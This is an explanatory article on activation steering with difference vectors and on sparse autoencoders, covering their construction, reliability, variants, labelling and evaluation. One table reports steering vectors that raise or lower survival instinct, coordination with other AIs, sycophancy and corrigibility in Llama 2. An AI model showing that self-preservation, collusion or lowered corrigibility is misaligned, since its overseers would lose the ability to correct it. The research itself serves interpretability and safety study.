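# Sparse autoencoders and conceptors: finding and steering features in model activations

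## What is a difference vector, and why look for something finer?

Sparse autoencoders and conceptors are two tools for reading and editing a neural network's activations. An activation is the long list of numbers produced at each of the many steps between the network's input and output. Activations carry information about both the input and the upcoming output, so researchers read them to learn what a model represents. Researchers also steer models, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training).

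The simplest way to steer a model is to add a fixed difference vector to its activations. This vector is the average activation on examples that have some property minus the average on examples that lack it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that breaks an activation down into many candidate features. A feature is a property of the input or the coming output that the model represents. A conceptor is a matrix that filters activations through a region fitted to examples. Advocates of SAEs and conceptors promise finer control than a difference vector gives. How useful that would be depends on what exactly is wrong with the difference vector.

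### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts of the model that matter for steering. Each token enters the model as a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector, making it a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a prediction. The activation at layer 13 for the fifth token is the value of the residual stream at that layer and position.

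The vectors are long, with 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL (OpenAI, 2019) and 8,192 in the largest Llama 2 model (Meta, 2023). To represent a whole prompt with one activation, researchers usually take the one at the last token. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains that they do this because attention gives the last position information from all the earlier context.

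### Features as directions

Adding a vector to an activation would be an odd thing to try if the numbers had no simple structure. The bet behind it is the linear representation hypothesis. On this view each basic feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each f is a feature's direction, and each a is how strongly that feature is present. We can read a feature by projecting h onto its direction, and strengthen it by adding more of f to h.

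Turner and colleagues trace the idea back to word vectors, where arithmetic on the vectors captured some analogies, and to image generators, where moving along one direction put a smile on a face. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which earlier work found directions in language models.

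This evidence is limited because, as *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) points out, most tests of the hypothesis use prompts much like those used to find the direction. Any smooth function looks linear close enough to a point, so these tests can't show that one direction works everywhere, as the hypothesis claims. Only tests on unfamiliar prompts can support that claim.

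A second complication is superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of human text plausibly needs to represent far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This can work because only a few features are active at any one time.

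For example, if three features lie in a plane with directions 120 degrees apart, moving one unit along the first lowers the reading on each of the other two by half a unit, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. In thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so this interference is much smaller, but a large enough push along one feature will still change the readings on others.

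### How to build a difference vector

Turner and colleagues introduced the simplest form of the method, Activation Addition. Earlier work had used gradient descent to search for each steering vector separately, whereas Turner and colleagues computed theirs by subtraction. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, multiplied the result by a coefficient, and added it at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, but with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when the vector was added. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

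A single pair of prompts is a weak basis for a difference vector. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, frequency and whatever else the model represents about the two words, and the vector includes all these differences. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Most later studies test this version, called CAA. It works as follows.

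1. Collect two sets of prompts, one that shows the property and one that shows its absence or opposite.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activation at one layer and one token position.
3. Average each set, which gives μ₊ and μ₋.
4. Subtract: v = μ₊ − μ₋.
5. Run the model on a new prompt and, at the chosen layer, replace the activation h with h + βv.

The number β is the gain (papers also write c or λ). A negative gain pushes away from the property.

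Panickssery and colleagues built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question asks the model to consent to a change that would make it use more slang, with "(A)" for yes and "(B)" for no. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, where the activation is recorded. Their formula averages the difference within each pair, which equals the difference between the averages. Pairing still helps because whatever the two prompts share cancels out. They used between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour and tried every layer; layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model. They then added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

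The same object also appears in the literature as the mean-difference vector, difference-in-means or DiffMean. (A simpler relative averages one set of prompts and subtracts nothing; mean-centring, which removes a general average from it, improves its results.)

### Why people keep using it

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (February 2025) described difference-in-means as the most widely used way to compute a steering vector, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still describes it as widely used. A good part of the reason is that it needs little compute. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a single graphics processor per vector, because the method only runs the model forwards and computes no gradients. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two processors.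 That difference is modest in absolute terms, but the vector also leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a user can change its strength or sign between prompts.

Steering with a difference vector also often works. The table shows the average probability, over 50 test questions, that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer matching each behaviour when the vector was subtracted, left out or added.

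| Behaviour | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

In six of the seven rows, steering shifts the behaviour in the intended direction. The exception is sycophancy, which drops slightly whether the vector is added or subtracted. The vectors also add to the effect of instructions. A system prompt asking for corrigibility brought the probability to 0.79, and adding the vector brought it to 0.93. Steering did little harm to general ability. On a sample of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between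 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending on the vector and its sign. Larger gains degraded the text, so Panickssery and colleagues kept the gain small.

So the difference vector is a serious baseline, and in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, SAEs had to compete against it.

### What one vector cannot separate

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, the first for politeness and the second for the length of the coming answer. Polite prompts average (2, 1.5) and rude ones average (0, 0.5). The second numbers differ because the polite examples happened to call for fuller answers. The difference vector is (2, 1). Adding it to an activation at (0.5, 1) gives (2.5, 2), which makes the answer longer as well as more polite, even though only politeness was meant to change. Halving the gain halves both effects, so their ratio stays the same.

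The first problem with difference vectors is that they mix together all the properties that differ between the two sets of examples. In the toy case, choosing polite and rude prompts with the same average length fixes this, and the vector becomes (2, 0). In a real model nobody has labelled the axes, so an experimenter can only balance the properties that come to mind. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) cites earlier findings that hand-written contrasts, typically questions with an explicit answer label, can capture shortcuts instead of the intended mechanism. Superposition adds a second problem, because even perfectly balanced examples cannot separate politeness from length if the model's own directions for them overlap. This problem is in the model rather than the data, so a tool that fixes the first problem may not fix it.

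The second complaint is that steering adds the same vector to every activation. Adding (2, 1) moves a rude activation at (−1, 1) to (1, 2), which may be about right. It also moves an already polite one at (3, 1) to (5, 2), which may be far outside anything the model produces without steering. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) describe this geometrically as translating the whole cloud of activations by a fixed amount, regardless of the cloud's shape or where a given point lies in it.

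The third complaint is also about shape. Say half of the polite prompts are curt but courteous, at (2, 0), and the other half are elaborate, at (2, 3). Their average is still (2, 1.5), where no polite prompt lies. The difference vector has one dimension and can only record that average. It loses how far the examples spread and which properties rise and fall together within the polite set. Postmus and Abreu make the loss of these correlations a main argument for conceptors. SAEs are mainly meant to address the first complaint, by separating the features that a difference vector combines.

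### How reliable are difference vectors?

These complaints would matter little if difference vectors worked as intended on nearly every input. Early papers mostly reported averages, which can look good even when a vector fails on many inputs.

Tan and colleagues were the first to look at individual inputs in detail. They built difference vectors for 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of multiple-choice questions about model behaviour and personality, and tested them on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They varied the gain from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line through the results. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect. In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs had a negative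 slope.

Part of the variation had a trivial source, the letter that labelled the desired answer. On some datasets the model was easier to steer when that letter was B, and on others when it was A. Tan and colleagues had already randomised the letters in the examples, so the usual precaution against a mixed vector was not enough. When they changed the instructions in the prompt, datasets that had steered well under the original prompt still tended to steer well (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though the effect was somewhat weaker on average. The same datasets also tended to be steerable in both models, with a correlation of 0.77, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour and its examples than on the particular network.

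Braun and colleagues investigated why. They used 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. They tried seven formats for the example prompts, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked demonstrations and a filled-in answer. All seven had a positive effect on average, but each moved the model the wrong way on roughly a third of the test inputs. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

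Repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples gave almost identical vectors, so the unreliability is not sampling noise, and more examples would not have helped much. Surprisingly, vectors from different prompt styles could point in very different directions (cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle) and still steer about equally well. This casts some doubt on the idea that each behaviour has one true direction.

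Agreement among the examples did predict success. Each pair of prompts yields its own difference, and Braun and colleagues measured how closely these differences lined up with their average. In the politeness plane, pairing the two kinds of polite prompt with a rude one at (0, 0.5) gives differences of (2, −0.5) and (2, 2.5). Their cosines to the average, (2, 1), are about 0.76 and 0.91, so one push along the average would suit both fairly well. In the datasets that steered worst, many of the differences were close to perpendicular to their average. A second predictor was how cleanly the positive and negative examples separated along the vector. Both can be computed before steering, which makes them useful checks.

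The one-third figure may overstate the problem, since a negative shift in the logit difference means only that the desired answer became less likely relative to the other one. The model may still have chosen it, and some of the shifts may be tiny. But choosing between two letters is an easy setting, and success there need not carry over to ordinary text. In Panickssery and colleagues' own results for Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the refusal vector raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.74 to 0.89 on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4's average rating of refusal in free-form answers stayed at 4.62 out of 10.

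Two or three models from 2023 and early 2024 are also too few to support a general conclusion. The widest survey, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It did not test contrastive difference vectors, so its results are only indirect evidence. The most similar method it tested uses function vectors. This method averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms, and adds the sum of those averages to the residual stream. The survey compared the resulting accuracy with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five demonstrations. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task, and a long search over settings raised the share to 52%. Some models did not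 respond at any layer. These results give reason to doubt that the agreement Tan and colleagues found between two models would hold across many more, but confirming this would require a comparable survey of difference vectors.

Newer work examines what steering changes besides its target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B while steering towards B weakened A. Overlap between two clean directions is mutual, so it is unlikely to explain this pattern. Mixed vectors could explain it, as could later layers that respond non-linearly to the steering. The side effects were regular enough to forecast before steering, so users can be warned about them, though forecasting does not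 make the vector more precise.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the earlier study, Braun (2026) attributes most of the unreliability to the form of the edit, arguing that a single constant shift is too simple to approximate behaviours that the model often represents non-linearly. The evidence fits that explanation, but it is correlational, and badly chosen examples would also produce scattered differences. Braun and colleagues were unsure whether their results would carry over to more expressive edits that pass an activation through a projection matrix.

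## How does a sparse autoencoder split an activation into candidate features?

A difference vector is computed from two sets of examples, so it includes every accidental difference between them. To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers instead run a language model on ordinary text and collect its activations at one layer. The SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers label each direction after training, by inspecting what it responds to, rather than choosing the properties in advance.

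### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has a single hidden layer. Its encoder computes that layer from the activation, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that layer:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

- x is the activation, a vector of d numbers (h in the formulas for steering).
- z is the code, a vector of m numbers. Each number is the value of one hidden unit, or latent, on this token.
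- W_enc is a matrix with m rows and d columns. Row i holds the weights with which latent i reads the activation.
- W_dec is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Column i is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that this latent adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active.
- b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, or biases.
- σ is a function that sets most of the code to zero. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.
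- x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

The decoder computes x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a decoder direction. Apart from the bias b_dec, this is the weighted sum that the linear representation hypothesis describes, with decoder directions in place of the model's feature directions.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small on average:

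L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. S(z) measures how much of the code is in use, and λ sets its weight. The early SAEs for language models used L1, the sum of the entries' absolute values, for S(z) because it falls smoothly as entries shrink. L0, the number of non-zero entries, is the more natural measure, but it stays the same when an entry drops from 0.9 to 0.8, so it gives gradient descent no signal.

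A network could lower the L1 penalty without making the code any sparser. If it halved every entry of z and doubled the length of every decoder direction, x̂ would stay the same and the penalty would halve. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) prevents this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) instead multiplies each entry in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

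### Why so many latents, and so few active at once

The hidden layer is usually much wider than the activation, because a model may store more features than it has dimensions (superposition). In that case, an SAE with only one latent per dimension cannot give each feature its own direction. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used up to 256 latents per dimension.

Width alone does not make an SAE's latents sparse or interpretable. An SAE with 2d latents could rebuild every activation perfectly by storing the positive and negative parts of each coordinate in separate latents. On each token, about half of its latents would be active, and each would be as hard to interpret as the coordinate it copied.

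When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many codes rebuild the same activation, so we can't identify the right code from how well it rebuilds the activation. Bricken and colleagues compare the task to inverting a very rectangular matrix. It becomes feasible if we assume that the code is sparse, meaning nearly all of its entries are zero. This assumption is natural because superposition depends on the same kind of sparsity. If some of the model's features are active most of the time, we have less reason to expect the sparsest code to be right.

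### Three directions in a plane

Take the three overlapping directions from the earlier example of superposition, 120 degrees apart, as decoder directions of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, with ReLU and no biases, each latent's activation is the dot product of the input with that latent's decoder direction, or zero if the dot product is negative.

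For the input (2, 0), the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the code is (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), an exact copy. The code (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild this input exactly, because the three directions add up to zero. But its L1 sparsity penalty is 5 rather than 2, so the first code has the lower loss.

Now suppose two features are present at once, each with strength 1. The input is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the code we want is (1, 1, 0). The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, because each of the two active directions lowers the other's dot product by 0.5. The resulting code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the rebuilt activation is half as long as the input.

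Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the reading for this input, but it would also change the first case's reading from 2, which is correct, to 4. No encoder of this form gets every pair right. The correct formula for latent 1 depends on whether latent 2 or latent 3 is active with it, and a single weighted sum followed by ReLU can't switch between two formulas.

A slower algorithm could search for the sparsest exact code for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of this general kind but chose the SAE, partly because it can handle far more data. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't use. A layer of the model applies a weighted sum and a simple non-linear function to its input, much as the encoder does, so an encoder of similar power seemed less likely to recover such features.

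### The main variants and the faults they address

The L1 penalty is meant to switch off unneeded latents, but it also lowers the values of the needed ones, a side effect called shrinkage. For the earlier input (2, 0), with only latent 1 active at value c, the loss is (2 − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best value is 1.8, although the feature's true strength is 2.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested whether the L1 penalty pushes down latent values in trained SAEs. They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the latent values that best reconstructed each activation. In SAEs trained with L1, these values were higher on average than the encoder's original values, as one would expect if the penalty had pushed the originals down.

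Their remedy was TopK, an older idea that they scaled up. The encoder keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. Because this rule guarantees sparsity, the loss is just the squared error, and the experimenter can choose k directly instead of searching for a λ that gives the desired count. TopK SAEs showed no such bias, and they reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs of equal sparsity, by a margin that grew with width. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or the last word of a legal clause. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to set only the average number of latents per token.

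JumpReLU lets the number vary. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ. A reading above θ passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. An ordinary ReLU latent can ignore weak readings only by means of a negative bias, which lowers the strong readings too. With a bias of −0.6, a reading of 0.5 becomes 0 and a reading of 2 becomes 1.4. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.6, the results are 0 and 2. (A threshold does not cure interference. In the plane above, it would erase both of the readings of 0.5.)

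The jump makes training difficult because a step function is flat everywhere except at the step, so it gives no useful gradient. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate gradient during training. This method also let the team penalise L0 directly, so there was no L1 term to cause shrinkage. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, they report that their autoencoder rebuilds activations more faithfully than TopK at a given sparsity. Gao and colleagues had found TopK best overall in a comparison that included an earlier thresholded ReLU. Each team's own variant did best in its own tests, and the teams used different models, so I would not infer a general ranking from either result.

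BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies TopK's rule to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token separately. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with readings 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the other with readings 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 2 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2. The average is still two per token, but three come from the first token and one from the second. Outside training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in the batch.

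In a very wide SAE, latents for general properties tend to split into narrower ones or stop firing in some cases that narrower latents cover. Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann et al., 2025) address this by nesting several SAEs of increasing size inside one another. The smallest group of latents must rebuild the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes it must do the same, and so on up to the full width. Training minimizes the sum of these errors, which favors general latents in the smallest group.

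Researchers still use the older forms alongside the newer ones. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, to check that their conclusions did not depend on one way of enforcing sparsity.

### Training data, dead latents and width

SAEs are trained on a language model's activations from large collections of text, while the model's weights stay frozen. Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million activations per SAE, and each run took less than an hour on one GPU. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion and judged that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

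Large SAEs waste much of their capacity on dead latents, which have stopped activating. An inactive latent contributes nothing to the output, so in the basic design a latent that is never active receives no gradient and tends to stay dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE had only about 12 million working latents.

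Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by periodically resetting their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, which gives them a gradient again. Up to 90% of latents died in some of their runs without such measures, compared with only 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents that used them.

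An SAE generally has to be wider to include latents for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues checked their three SAEs for latents that matched particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. As a rough rule, an SAE had an even chance of containing a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. With 12 million working latents, that means a concept mentioned about once in every 12 million tokens or a little less often. By extension, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working latents, which is a serious obstacle to finding latents for rare but dangerous behaviours.

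In their London test, Claude 3 Sonnet, the Anthropic model they studied, could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Information about the other boroughs may still be present, since several broader latents can jointly pick out one place, but nobody can read or edit those boroughs through a single latent.

Wider SAEs also rebuild activations more accurately, but accuracy is a poor guide to the right width. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a direction for every possible activation. Such an SAE would reveal no structure in the activations. In practice, width depends mostly on the computing budget and on how fine-grained a list of candidate features the researcher wants.

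### How a latent gets its label

Training produces a long list of unnamed directions. People can work out what a latent responds to by reading the texts on which it is most active, but not for millions of latents. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from OpenAI that hands the reading to language models:

1. Run the model and the SAE on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and record the latent's value on every token.
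2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest values and show five of them to GPT-4, together with the values. Ask it to describe what activates the latent.
3. Give that description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the latent's value on each token of ten more fragments, five of them highly activating and five random.
4. Correlate the predictions with the true values. The correlation is the label's score.

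The scoring matters because a language model will produce a fluent description of almost anything. The descriptions of the first five latents in one of the SAEs scored from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for one about the digit 5. A score of −0.11 means the description was useless for predicting when the latent would be active.

A label can also get a high score even though it is too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" gets a high score because it covers every case in which the unit is active and the test contains few other uses of the word. This kind of mistake becomes more serious as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

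One precaution is to check weak activations as well as strong ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active. This share was only 25% where the latent was barely active and rose to 98% where it was strongly active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations of each of several latents from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Again, strong activations fitted the labels well and weak ones less so. They had more trouble measuring whether a latent is active whenever its concept appears, because they lacked an unbiased way of generating text about a concept.

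Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, check both directions using labels from people instead of a language model. The labels are tags, such as "baseball", that users add to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each latent, they measure the share of a post's tokens on which the latent is active, treat a large enough share as a prediction of the tag, and score those predictions against the real tags. A latent scores well only if it predicts the tag for most of the posts that have it and few of the others. This method can only find concepts that somebody has already tagged.

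All these checks concern what activates a latent, so they don't show how it affects the output. Bricken and colleagues tested this by giving Claude a latent's description and asking which next tokens the latent would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for ordinary neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. But Hoang and colleagues later removed single latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations in many contexts and found that few had one consistent effect on the output. A latent can have a clear label and matter to the model's answer even if its effect can't be predicted from the label alone.

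### What the founding studies found

The first results came from small models. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They scored 150 latents per layer in the smaller model and compared them with the raw coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers, the SAE's latents were much easier to describe than the alternatives. By layer 4, however, the SAE did only about as well as ICA, and in the final layer it was barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late features may be better described by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure doesn't measure.

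Some of their latents had clear roles. One was active mainly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. They also tested sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should finish with "Bob". To shift the prediction towards a different name, they had to change fewer SAE latents than PCA directions, which is direct but narrow evidence that SAE latents give finer control.

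Bricken and colleagues studied an even simpler model, a transformer with a single layer, and took their activations from the 512 neurons of its feed-forward network rather than from the residual stream. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096. Besides the latent for Arabic script, they describe latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters). One member of the team then rated samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Anything above 8 on his scale counted as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. He was the only rater and belonged to the research team, but personal taste is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

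Neither study showed that the method would work on a model in production. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of one, Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the latents were surprisingly abstract. One was active on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Others each responded to one concept in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. The best known of these, for the Golden Gate Bridge, was used in a public demonstration of steering. Most of the latents also did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of a random sample, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

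In every study, the SAEs missed a substantial part of the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

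Gao and colleagues ran the same replacement test on GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent SAE. GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. A more common measure compares the damage from replacing an activation to the damage from deleting it, and the same SAE scores 98.2% on it. Deleting the residual stream does so much damage that almost any replacement scores well, so near-perfect scores on this measure can be misleading.

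### The open suites

Few groups can afford to train SAEs at this scale, and most current research uses SAEs that a developer or a larger team has released. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, from 2024, contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model, with widths from about 16,000 to about 1 million latents. Llama Scope, also from 2024, contains 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and uses Matryoshka training.

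Pretrained SAEs often come with labels for their latents. The public website Neuronpedia hosts automatically generated descriptions of latents for some, but not all, Gemma Scope SAEs. The choice of a labeled SAE can affect results in ways that are easy to miss. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the AxBench comparison used SAEs that already had labels on Neuronpedia, and that these were among the less sparse ones.

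## Are the features a sparse autoencoder finds really the model's own?

A well-fitting label shows that a latent picks out something in the text, but the model may have no such feature. An SAE can rebuild activations accurately without its latents matching any concept people would recognise, and latents that do match such concepts can play little part in the model's computation. Finer control depends mostly on whether the model uses the latents' directions, which is the hardest thing to test.

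### How to score an SAE

The usual score for reconstruction is variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The score treats every direction alike, although a small error in one direction may hurt the model's predictions more than a large error in another. Researchers therefore also compare the model's prediction loss when x̂ replaces the activation with its loss when zeros do. The result, called loss recovered, is the score that flattered GPT-4's SAE:

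(loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 3, the loss with x̂ is 3.2 and the loss with zeros is 13, the SAE recovers 98%.

SAEBench, a test suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in 2025, adds seven other measures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses all eight.

| Measure | Test | What it bears on |
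|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace the activation with the rebuilt one | Reconstruction |
| Sparse probing | Detect a named concept from one latent or a few | Match with concepts |
| Absorption | Look for cases where other latents take over part of a concept's main latent | Match with concepts |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model label a latent, then predict its activity on new text from the label | Match with concepts |
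| Spurious correlation removal | Remove a few latents to rid a classifier of a misleading cue | Effect of edits |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Remove the latents for one class and check that other classes stay the same | Effect of edits |
| RAVEL | Change one attribute of an entity and keep the others | Effect of edits |
| Unlearning | Suppress the latents for one domain and check what the model still knows | Effect of edits |

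Only the last two tests in the table use the model's own answers. The two above them measure the effect on a separate classifier that takes the edited activations as input.

In RAVEL, an experimenter copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. A learned mask selects which latents to copy. When Hoang and colleagues tested the country attribute on SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the mask selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. An SAE can therefore score well on RAVEL even when an attribute is spread over thousands of latents.

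### How sparsity splits and hides features

Some mismatches between latents and concepts follow directly from the training objective. In an example of feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text that split in a larger SAE into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. Suppose the model represents base64 in general with a direction f, and adds s₁, s₂ or s₃ for the three kinds. An SAE with a single latent along f misses what s₁, s₂ or s₃ adds. A wider SAE could have four latents, one for f and one for each s, and rebuild every case exactly with two of them active. But three latents along f + s₁, f + s₂ and f + s₃ also rebuild every case exactly, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours this second solution, which has no latent for base64 as a whole, so anyone who wants to read or edit base64 has to find all three latents.

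Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024), is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for words that start with L alongside a latent for the word "lion". Let the model's two features be perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the activation on "lion" is f_L + f_lion. There are two ways to rebuild it:

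- With one latent along f_L and one along f_lion, both are active at 1. The L0 count is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2.
- With the "lion" latent along f_L + f_lion (scaled back to length 1), that latent alone is active at √2. The L0 count is 1 and the L1 penalty is about 1.41.

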